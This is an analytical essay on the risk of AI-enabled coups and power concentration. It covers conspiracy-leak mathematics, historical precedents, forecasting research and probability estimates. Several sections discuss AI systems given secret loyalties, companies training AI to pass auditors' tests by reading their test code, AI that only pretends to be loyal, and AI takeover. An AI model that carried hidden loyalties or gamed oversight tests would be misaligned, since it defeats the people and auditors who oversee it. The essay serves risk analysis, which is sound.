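The same account explains how quickly a coup can collapse when it looks unlikely to succeed. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the ruling general across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry announced that it was back in control, as allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports. AI could also remove the uncertainty that plotters exploit. Officers can't safely ask one another whether they would resist a coup, but a government could publish the rules its military AI follows in a crisis and let several parties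 test them, though this would help only if the tests could detect whether the AI had a secret loyalty.

### How plots leak

Before plotters can announce a victory, they have to keep their plan secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for the chance that they fail. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in any given year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

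*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

The term (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that all *N* people keep quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them talks. Grimes treats that chance as the average number of leaks per year. The exponential then gives the chance of at least one leak in *t* years, if leaks occur at random and independently.

Grimes estimated *p* from three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per year to 245 in a million. The table shows what they imply over five years.

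| People who know | Chance of a leak, lowest *p* | Chance of a leak, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

Grimes wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which he assumed would have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Even with the lowest *p*, such a secret would have a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. The formula behaves oddly for groups this large because the term in square brackets can't exceed 1. Even a plot that included everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of staying secret for a year. This limit makes almost no difference for a plot of 50 people.

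The estimates of *p* are a more serious weakness. The three cases are the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted far more conspirators than there probably were, to be generous to believers in conspiracies. For the surveillance programme he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years, which produced his lowest *p*. If only 300 had known, *p* would be a hundred times higher, and the risk of exposure for 50 plotters over five years would rise from 0.1% to 9.6%.

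On the other hand, all three secrets came out, and a sample of exposed conspiracies can't include any that stayed hidden. Grimes conceded that this might make his *p* too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody can check this without counting the conspiracies that are still hidden. Also, none of the three was a plot to seize power. Coup plotters have a strong reason to stay silent, since discovery could mean prison or death, but the first to confess might hope for a pardon.

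Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy, but his own cases suggest otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic work between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The internet surveillance had been running for five or six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. A plotter needs secrecy only until he has won, so a leak that comes too late, or reaches someone who won't act, may not stop him.

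Grimes later found a mistake in his treatment of groups that change in size, which he put right in *Correction* (2016). He had multiplied the current yearly rate of leaks by the whole time elapsed, which works only if the rate is constant. For a shrinking group, the chance that the secret had come out appeared to rise and then fall, as if people could forget a scandal they had read about. The corrected formula adds up the rate over time:

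*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] d*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of people at time *s*. The figures in the table stand, because they assume a constant number.

The correction matters for AI power grabs because a plotter might replace his helpers as his AI improves. Suppose his circle has 50 people in the first year and five in each of the next four years. With the highest *p*, the formula gives a 1.7% chance of a leak over the five years, compared with 5.9% if the circle stays at 50. But the lower figure is correct only if the 45 people who left can no longer talk. If they are alive and remember the plan, *N* is still 50, and some of them now have a grievance. AI therefore protects a secret much better if the plotter has the AI before he recruits anyone.

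### AI systems as accomplices

Forethought replies that AI could replace human helpers, and the CEO in Kastner's story confides in no other person. By Grimes's formula, a lone plotter has a negligible chance of giving himself away. Davidson thinks a plot inside a company might need few people even before AI does all the work. The most useful accomplices would be the staff who shape an AI's goals and the staff who test for hidden ones. If the first team could read the second team's test code, it could train the AI to pass the tests without the second team's help. Davidson says he doesn't know exactly how the companies organise this work, but he recommends keeping such teams apart.

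AI accomplices also leave evidence. A company may keep old copies of its systems and records of the data it trained them on. Davidson imagines that somebody could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy and discover a secret loyalty. A president who openly demands obedient AI doesn't run this risk. But Davidson suggests that, for much of the period in which AI is speeding up its own development, an executive who asked might learn that he probably couldn't get away with a secret loyalty.

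The plotter would also need loyal weapons, which is harder than having one loyal system. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems that control different kinds of equipment, and he calls the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one a simplification. A company's AI would have to help design all of this so that the plotter could take control of it, while military contractors checked the designs and security staff looked for foreign spies. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

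Like Kastner's CEO, the plotter also can't tell whether his AI is loyal or only pretending to be. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem with Davidson.

Davidson replied that an AI that can deceive doesn't necessarily want to deceive its maker. The company might also have much better tests than outside auditors. It could train the AI to pass the auditors' tests while keeping its own best tests out of the training, so that their results stayed informative. He expects companies to be able to create secret loyalties before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. An AI scheming alone must work out how to pass unfamiliar tests, whereas a company could put a million AI researchers on the problem and train the system on what they found.

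Filan still thought a cautious executive with a comfortable life would be put off by even a 5% chance that the AI was disloyal. Suppose the executive values his present life at 1, ruling the country at *R*, and losing everything at 0. If his coup has an even chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the AI, he will attempt it only if *R* is more than 2. A 5% chance of betrayal by the AI raises that threshold to 2.1, so it would deter hardly anyone who wasn't already deterred. A 50% chance would raise it to 4. Doubts about the AI's loyalty therefore protect the public only if they are large, or if the plotter is unusually afraid of being betrayed by it.

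Davidson added that a company might already be willing to sell its AI widely despite a 5% risk, in which case a plot adds less danger than it seems to. But he conceded a point he hadn't considered before, that a plotter would have to spread his AI through the armed forces faster than his competitors spread theirs. An executive too worried about misalignment to release his product would therefore have to hold off on a coup too.

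### The Bolsheviks in 1917

If seizing power took great competence, successful plots should look competent. The Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, had enormous consequences, yet its organisers made many mistakes. On 10 October 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, the party's Central Committee voted ten to two for an armed uprising. The two opponents, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, kept arguing against it. On 18 October, a week before the uprising, a newspaper outside the party printed Kamenev's objections, which publicly confirmed the plan. Lenin demanded the expulsion of both men, but the party kept them, and Kamenev went on to chair the congress that approved the new government.

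The operation was clumsy too. On the morning of 25 October Lenin announced that the government had fallen, while its ministers were still meeting in the Winter Palace. The attack on the palace was meant to start around midday but was delayed until night. The attackers had agreed on a red lantern as the signal and then couldn't find one, and the heavy guns in the fortress across the river weren't ready to fire. The attackers arrested the ministers at about two the next morning.

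The Bolsheviks succeeded despite these mistakes because their opponents were so weak. Most of the city's large garrison either supported the uprising or stayed out of it, and many of the palace's few defenders went home during the day. Lenin announced a victory he hadn't yet won, and hardly anyone who was armed challenged the claim, which is close to what Singh describes. Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), even counts the party's openness and internal disagreements among its strengths, because they kept its leaders in touch with what workers and soldiers would support.

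So a group can take a capital despite quarrels, leaks and bad planning, which answers the objection about able and united plotters. But the Bolsheviks had hundreds of thousands of members and majorities in the elected workers' and soldiers' councils of Petrograd and Moscow. They also had to fight a civil war for years to keep power. Their success therefore can't show that a plotter could manage without mass support, and Kastner's CEO would still have to rely on his AI to do so.

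Two other bids for power in Petrograd failed in the same year. In July the Bolsheviks took part in armed demonstrations that collapsed, and Lenin went into hiding. In August General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the city, but railway workers blocked their trains and agitators talked the soldiers out of fighting. Between July and October the government lost most of its remaining support, but the Bolsheviks did not become master plotters. A critic of a power-grab scenario could therefore spend less time on whether the plotter is a genius and more on whether his opponents would be as weak as the Russian government was that autumn.

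### Three conquerors as precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, made the best-known argument from historical surprises in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, with a few ships and at most a few thousand men, seized several of the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade between 1507 and 1515.

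Kokotajlo points out that these men had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they invaded. Their technology and skill in diplomacy and strategy were better than their opponents', but not enormously so. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a moderate advantage, and that an AI takeover is therefore less implausible than people think. Kokotajlo was writing about AI that acts for itself, but the argument would apply equally to a person with better AI than anyone else.

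Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor, before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons had then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading more history. Afonso is his strongest case against the objection, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

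Another objection is that the forces weren't small. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs joined the siege of the capital, and Spaniards were a tiny minority of the attackers. Pizarro also found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule, and a local privateer, Timoji, helped Afonso take Goa. Defenders can reply that this supports their case, because they fear that an AI with superhuman political skill would win over other people's armies in the same way. The precedent is less relevant to stories in which the plotter needs no people at all, since Cortés depended on human allies who could have left him.

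The choice of cases is the weakest part of the argument. Kokotajlo picked three men because they succeeded, and many similar expeditions failed. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba led about a hundred men to Yucatán, lost around half of them in battle and died of his wounds. Juan Ponce de León died from a wound he received in Florida in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had tried to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four people from that march are known to have survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

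Three successes refute the claim that a small force can *never* conquer an empire, but they don't show how often it happens. Three successes in ten such expeditions would suggest that a moderate advantage usually helped a great deal, while three in a hundred might have been luck. To use the argument as evidence about probability, someone would have to list the expeditions by their size and advantages before looking at how they ended.

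### Why surprises need a count

The same problem affects any list of surprises. Suppose experts consider 500 possible political upheavals, give each a 1% chance and are exactly right. About five will happen. A writer could describe those five in detail, quote the experts who had dismissed them and wrongly conclude that experts underestimate upheavals. Trump's nomination in 2016 was a surprise of this kind, and we can learn little from it about whether forecasters generally underestimate the chance of such events.

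People also forget the upheavals that experts expected and that never came, because there is no event to tell a story about. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but fewer than ten did. To learn whether experts tend to dismiss real dangers or to imagine false ones, researchers have to record many forecasts in advance and wait to see which come true.

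### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared forecasts of two kinds of rare political change with what had happened by 2022. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change by secession, force or negotiation.

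The questions covered only countries where change seemed possible, so forecasters couldn't improve their scores with easy cases such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change (12%), as did 9 of the 40 border questions (23%). The table counts both kinds of mistake and leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%. Specialists were people whose careers had involved the subject, and the others were mostly well-educated generalists.

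| Forecasters | Forecasts above 50% | Change never came | Forecasts below 50% | Change came anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 66 | 15 (23%) | 792 | 18 (2%) |
| Others, on nuclear status | 83 | 37 (45%) | 1,711 | 65 (4%) |
| Border specialists | 74 | 18 (24%) | 1,066 | 96 (9%) |
| Others, on borders | 151 | 41 (27%) | 2,238 | 214 (10%) |

Both sides of the argument about power grabs can find support in border specialists' forecasts. When the specialists thought a change unlikely, they were right 91% of the time, so their doubts usually deserved some weight. But of their 152 forecasts about border changes that did happen, 96 (63%) gave a probability below 50%. Both facts can be true because most possible changes never happen.

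Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On borders, both groups still beat a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule used the actual rate, which nobody could have known in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. An AI power grab involves both kinds of question. Analysts can count military robots much as they count centrifuges, but predicting whether officers would resist a coup is more like predicting whether a province will secede.

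Specialists showed little sign of exaggerating the danger to make their subject seem important. Forecasters in general overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but nuclear specialists did so less than the others. Both groups tended to underestimate border changes, though this was clear only for the five-year forecasts. Specialists in AI power grabs might behave differently, particularly those who chose the subject because they were already worried about it.

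Many people also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If the risk is 10% in every five years, it is 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for the later periods than this calculation implies. Someone who gives a reasonable figure for an AI power grab in the next five years could therefore give too low a figure for the next 25.

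The study is small and has other flaws, which the paper lists. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thought a change had a 4% chance had to give the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Much of the disagreement about AI power grabs may be about probabilities this small, and the study can't show whether people judge them well.

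In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. This question is the closest parallel to an AI power grab because it concerned something with no precedent under modern conditions. Nuclear specialists put the chance at 11% over 25 years, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no attack came. They would have scored worse if one had, and their good record on other questions would have done little to make up for it. We also can't tell from the outcome how large the danger was. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear attack.

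## Numerical estimates of the risk and how they are built

Several people who study AI power grabs have estimated how likely one is, although there are no past cases to count. Their estimates run from 2% to 23%, but they are estimates of different things, so the highest number doesn't necessarily come from the most worried person.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23% if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The piece appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, but its author, who posts on LessWrong as nonplus, presents the figures as personal estimates and not as Forethought's position.

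### Where the 23% comes from

The post lists the main routes to this outcome and gives each a probability that combines a gut estimate with the output of a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, but about narrower questions.

For example, suppose someone's immediate guess for a route is 4%. They then split it into three steps with chances of 60%, 50% and 30%, each given the ones before, which multiply to 9%. Since the two figures differ, they don't yet have a settled opinion, and they might look again at the steps or settle on something in between. But splitting the route into steps can't add knowledge about the world, since all four numbers came from the same person's judgment. The ranges around the estimates are wide, as nonplus acknowledges.

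More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This needs no coup at home, because the rulers already control their own state. Davidson told AXRP that in countries such as China and Russia the executive has already accomplished "the first half or more" of the steps towards total control. He doubts that refusing to sell such countries advanced AI would do more than delay the danger, since he expects China to develop its own. The hard part of this route is therefore gaining a large enough lead over other countries to give the autocracy's rulers control of everyone else's future.

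The other large route is an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. Davidson's comparison of the two kinds of plotter on AXRP suggests that this partnership could be so dangerous because each partner has what the other lacks. A company has exclusive access to its best AI by default, while a head of state would have to interfere heavily in the AI's development to get the same access. A head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, while a company would have to hide any loyalty to itself that it built into the AI. The partners would also have reason to fear each other, because the company could make the AI loyal to itself and the head of state could seize the company.

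Company leaders contribute much less. According to nonplus, "Routes involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%." That figure could cover only the routes where company leaders act without a head of government, or every route that involves a company leader, including a partnership with a head of government. The first reading better fits the explanation, which is that a company has to get past its own government. The government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it, but this obstacle largely disappears if the head of government is part of the plot.

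Kastner's scenario is in effect a reply to this argument, because the CEO has already corrupted the AI by the time the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. If that is believable, the estimate for the company routes should be above 8%. Expecting officials to step in earlier, or to test the AI with tools the company doesn't control, is a reason to stay near 8% or go lower.

In these estimates, heads of government account for more than half of the risk, and company leaders for about a third (8 out of 23). A reader who knew only Kastner's and Forethought's stories might instead expect the typical plotter to run an AI project, as Kastner's CEO and Forethought's Dr Reeves both do.

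### Overlaps between the routes

Adding up the routes' probabilities assumes that no two routes can both happen. That is a bad assumption about coups, since a country can have more than one. It is easier to defend when the outcome is final control of the future, because only one group can end up with that. If a company seizes the United States and a foreign autocracy later defeats it, only the autocracy's route led to final control.

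The estimate for each route then has to allow for the chance that another succeeds first. Suppose two independent routes would each have a 20% chance of success if the other didn't exist. There is a 4% chance that both would have succeeded, but only one group can win. If each is equally likely to win in that case, each route has an 18% chance of producing the final ruler, and the total is 36% instead of 40%. This correction is small, but it grows with the number of routes and their probabilities.

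Real events may not fit into one route. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the nicest material benefits. People are getting rich and are happy to go along with it, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads and believes. If some of those oligarchs run AI companies and the president is their ally, this could be a company route, a partnership, or neither. A forecaster who included it in two routes and then added their probabilities would count it twice. Stead and Hobbs do not promise that the categories in their breakdown of the subject are mutually exclusive or complete. Tetlock found that experts' probabilities for separate scenarios can add up to far more than 100%, so anyone who builds a total from a list of routes should check it against a direct estimate of the whole.

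Shared prerequisites are a separate problem, which the two conditions on the 23% partly address. Every route in the estimate requires superintelligence that obeys its controllers. Because nonplus assumes this from the start, the probability of it doesn't have to be included in every route, and a reader can multiply the total by it once.

The 23% still depends on other prerequisites. Nearly all the routes seem to need a small group to have much better AI than its opponents. If, for illustration, the estimate gives this a 50% chance and no route works without it, then the chance of the outcome given such an advantage is 46%. A reader who put the chance of the advantage at 10%, because they expected the best AI to be widely available, would reduce the total from 23% to 4.6%.

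### Removing the conditions

The figure of 23% isn't the overall chance that a few people end up in control. To calculate that, a reader needs their own probability for each condition. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, gets

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 0.069,

or about 7%. The next table repeats the calculation for other readers, all of whom accept the 23%.

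| Chance of superintelligence this century | Alignment solved: 20% | Alignment solved: 50% | Alignment solved: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 10% | 17% |

The results in the table differ by a factor of twelve, although the people listed don't disagree about how power grabs work. Those who are optimistic about alignment get higher numbers because a plotter needs an obedient AI.

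These are also only the contributions of one branch. A small group might take control with AI that falls short of superintelligence, or with a superintelligence that isn't reliably obedient. The full calculation adds the three possibilities:

P(control) = P(S and A) × P(control given S and A) + P(S and not A) × P(control given S and not A) + P(not S) × P(control given not S).

S means that superintelligence arrives, and A means that researchers solve alignment. The reader who got 7% assigns a 30% probability to each of the first two branches and 40% to the third. If they also think a small group has a 5% chance of lasting control in the second branch and a 1% chance in the third, those branches add 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points, bringing the total to about 9%.

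The two conditions may also affect which plotter is most likely to succeed. If alignment is solved through the government-led slowdown Kastner mentions, a company head is less likely to succeed, but a president may be more likely to, because the president's officials would know the technology well and have authority over it. The 23% has to average over these worlds and those in which alignment turned out to be easy. A reader who thinks only a slowdown could solve alignment should therefore reconsider the separate routes, as well as lower the probability that alignment gets solved.

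### Estimates for a company head and for the United States

Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, if there is no AI takeover, at 2% to 20%. The range reflects differences between colleagues' estimates rather than one person's uncertainty, and the odds implied by the highest estimate are about twelve times those implied by the lowest. The probability is higher if more than one person may share power, but Kastner doesn't say how much higher.

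When Filan asked Davidson on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%. He called the number "very made up" and said he would give AI takeover roughly the same probability. He did not specify a date or any conditions.

Filan asked why the number wasn't higher or lower. Davidson began with several things he considered fairly likely. He expected a very small number of companies to develop superintelligence. The government could take substantial control of it, but if it didn't, power would stay concentrated in companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. He thought those executives would probably want somewhat more influence, and cited Elon Musk's changes to the instructions of the chatbot Grok, which Davidson said made it promote political views Musk liked.

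He was less sure that an executive would go as far as installing a secret loyalty, or that nobody would have put checks in place by then. He was also unsure that the plan would work technically. He suggested giving two such steps 40% each, which multiply to 16%. To bring the overall estimate down to 10%, the likelier steps would have to multiply to about 62%, which is roughly what three steps at 85% each would give.

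While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether 10% was too low, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch and perhaps he should add the two risks. His doubt seems justified. The uncertain steps he described mostly concern a company executive, and a president who openly demands obedient robots doesn't need a secret loyalty. If each route had a 10% chance, the total would be 19% if they were independent and 20% if they couldn't both happen. The inputs matter at least as much as how they are combined. Raising the probability of each uncertain step from 40% to 50% raises a single route from 10% to nearly 16%, and lowering it to 30% brings the route below 6%.

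### Why the figures aren't comparable

The three estimates cover different outcomes, as a few imagined cases show.

| Imagined outcome | nonplus: 23% | AI Futures Project: 2–20% | Davidson: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO of an American company rules the world through loyal AI | Included | Included | Included |
| The CEO rules the world with nine allies | Included | Not included | Included |
| A US president ends democracy at home but doesn't dominate other countries | Not included | Not included | Included |
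| A few autocrats abroad overtake the democracies and control the future | Included | Not included | Not included |
| A president seizes the United States with AI that later takes power for itself | Ruled out by the conditions | Ruled out by the condition | Included |

Davidson described the last case on AXRP and still treats it as a coup.

The third case depends on how likely control of one country is to lead to control of the rest. Davidson thinks the United States would probably not dominate the world if power within it stayed divided. Many influential Americans are committed to trade and to friendly countries, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep the price down. A dictator could make those companies charge extortionate prices and ignore foreigners' interests. So a coup in Washington would make world domination more likely but would not guarantee it.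 If half of such coups led to world domination, a 10% chance of a coup would mean only a 5% chance of world domination by this route.

The conditions also matter. "No AI takeover" includes worlds in which superintelligence never arrives, while the 23% excludes them. The reader who gives superintelligence 60% and alignment 50% might think AI would take over in two-thirds of the cases in which superintelligence arrives without a solution to alignment. An AI takeover would then be 20% likely, and no takeover 80% likely. If this reader also accepts the 8% for company leaders and thinks they could succeed only with aligned superintelligence, their overall chance of success is 30% × 8%, or 2.4%. Given no AI takeover, it is 2.4% / 80%, or 3%.

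The same belief therefore gives a probability of 8% under one condition and 3% under the other, which is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range. The second figure would be about 7% for someone who is 95% sure of superintelligence and expects a takeover whenever alignment fails, because the two conditions would then cover almost the same possible futures.

The order of the estimates can even reverse. If the reader in the first example thought that an American coup also required aligned superintelligence, Davidson's overall estimate of 10% would imply a 33% chance of a coup given aligned superintelligence. Davidson's estimate would then be the more pessimistic one, though for an outcome that is easier to reach.

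### Whether such numbers mean anything

A sceptic can cite the forecasters' own statements, since nonplus relies on gut estimates even for the model's inputs and Davidson says he made his number up. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts about superintelligence that would justify trusting their guesses. Colleagues at the AI Futures Project presumably share much of their information, yet their estimates differ tenfold. Small changes to the steps can double or halve a result, so a figure such as 23% looks far more exact than the reasoning behind it. People can also easily repeat the number without its conditions, which turns a claim about one kind of future into an unconditional forecast.

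The rough agreement between the estimates is also only weak evidence that they are right, because the people involved know one another's work. Davidson helped write Forethought's report, and Forethought's newsletter published the route estimates. Kastner drew heavily on the report for the AI Futures Project's scenario and thanked the report's three authors for feedback and conversations. If the report exaggerates how easily AI could replace soldiers and officials, all three estimates may be too high for the same reason.

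Forecasters can reply that people who don't state a number usually still have one in mind. Everyone at the AI Futures Project could call Kastner's story "plausible" or a "serious risk", and a reader would never learn that one of them thinks the outcome ten times as likely as another does. Once they have given their numbers, they can look for the assumption they disagree about. Similarly, Davidson noticed that he might have left out a route only when he had to explain his 10% in an interview. It also helps that nonplus ends the post with the questions whose answers would most change the estimates.

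This is a good defence of stating numbers, but it doesn't make any particular number accurate. The comparison between routes may be somewhat more reliable than the total. If every estimate in the post were three times too high, company leaders would still account for about a third of the risk. But the comparison would be wrong if the forecaster had misjudged something that affects only some of the routes, such as how quickly a government would notice what a company was doing.

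Forecasters from outside this circle would provide a better check if they answered the same question. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises answered a different one, about AI takeover. A suitable question would name the outcome, the country and the date, for example whether the head of an AI company will rule the United States without legitimate authority by 2045. Each forecaster could estimate the probability of that outcome, the probability that aligned superintelligence arrives by 2045, and the probability of the outcome if it does. Two people who gave 2% and 20% for the outcome could then see whether they disagreed about the technology's arrival or about what a CEO could do with it.

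## Whether the scenarios can be proved wrong

Suppose a pessimist gives a 20% chance that the head of an AI company will rule the United States by 2045, and an optimist gives 2%. If 2045 passes without a coup, both can say they expected that. A reader who had found them equally credible should then favour the optimist by only 55% to 45%, because the optimist gave that outcome a 98% chance and the pessimist gave it 80%. A coup would shift the reader to 91% in favour of the pessimist, but by then the forecast would be too late to help anyone.

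A claim about the size of a risk can therefore be tested only across many forecasts. If the same two people disagreed in the same way about 50 unrelated events, the pessimist would expect ten to happen and the optimist would expect one, and the number that did happen would probably show who was closer.

A claim that a particular scenario will happen is wrong if even one of its events doesn't occur, so it is much easier to test than the claim that an AI power grab is *possible*. The claim of possibility is hardly testable, because a successful power grab would prove it but no number of years without one would refute it. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some essential step can't happen.

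### What the writers claim

Forethought and 80,000 Hours tell stories to illustrate a possibility and argue separately that it is likely enough to deserve attention. Davidson and nonplus estimate the size of the risk. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claiming that a particular story will happen. It describes its scenario as a "best guess" and its goal as "predictive accuracy", though it also calls the scenario one of many possible futures.

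In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note clarifying its title. When the scenario was published, its authors thought AI as capable as people was most likely to arrive in 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still have a median of 2030. If 2027 passes without such AI, the story as written will be wrong, but the authors' beliefs will have lost only a little support.

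People on both sides can slip from one kind of claim to another. A defender whose scenario has proved wrong may retreat to the much weaker claim that a coup is still possible. A critic may show that a scenario's dates are wrong and conclude that the risk is small, which doesn't follow.

### Excuses after a failed forecast

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common ways political experts explain away their mistakes. They say that the event they predicted almost happened, or that it will still happen and only their timing was off. Vague language makes such excuses easier, since "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context.

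People who issue warnings can also excuse a failed prediction by saying the disaster didn't happen because others listened to them. This is sometimes true, but it can be tested only if the forecaster says in advance which precautions would be enough.

*AI 2027* grades itself by a method close to the timing excuse. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely. If they are on track, the next step is to estimate how fast the world is moving compared with the story and adjust the dates. These adjustments are open and numerical, which makes them much better than an excuse invented afterwards. But an event that will never happen looks at first just like one that is late, and the method sets no minimum speed below which events would count as off track.

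### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most predictions without numbers were on pace. The table shows some of the results.

| *AI 2027*'s picture of 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
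| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Other American companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | The top companies were 0–2 months apart |

The overall figure is an average over categories of prediction, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. One of the original graphs also contained an error. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 104% of the speed the forecasting model had implied, but at only 66% of the speed the graph showed. Readers who had relied on the graph could reasonably insist on the lower score.

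Some predictions made in words were also hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. The chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a possible counterexample but are unsure how much it counts, because a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted.

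Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of programming more than a year earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still and admitted that their old method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what length of task an AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers.

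| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, AI automates programming in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI automates programming in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | AI automates programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | An even chance of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
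| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the last change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. The update puts AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical speed, which is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

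Critics can fairly say that dates that move this much in a year and a half aren't very useful. The latest ones also rest mainly on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the authors published a number that showed how badly their model had failed, which people trying to avoid being proved wrong don't usually do. Publishing it was probably easier because this failure, unlike the one in 2025, made their original story look better.

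### Steps that aren't due yet

Nearly all the graded predictions concern what AI can do, how much computing power it uses and how much money it earns. The main exception that bears directly on power grabs is the gap between companies. *AI 2027* predicted a larger gap than there turned out to be, which should reassure people, since a plotter would need a large lead. One reader of the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

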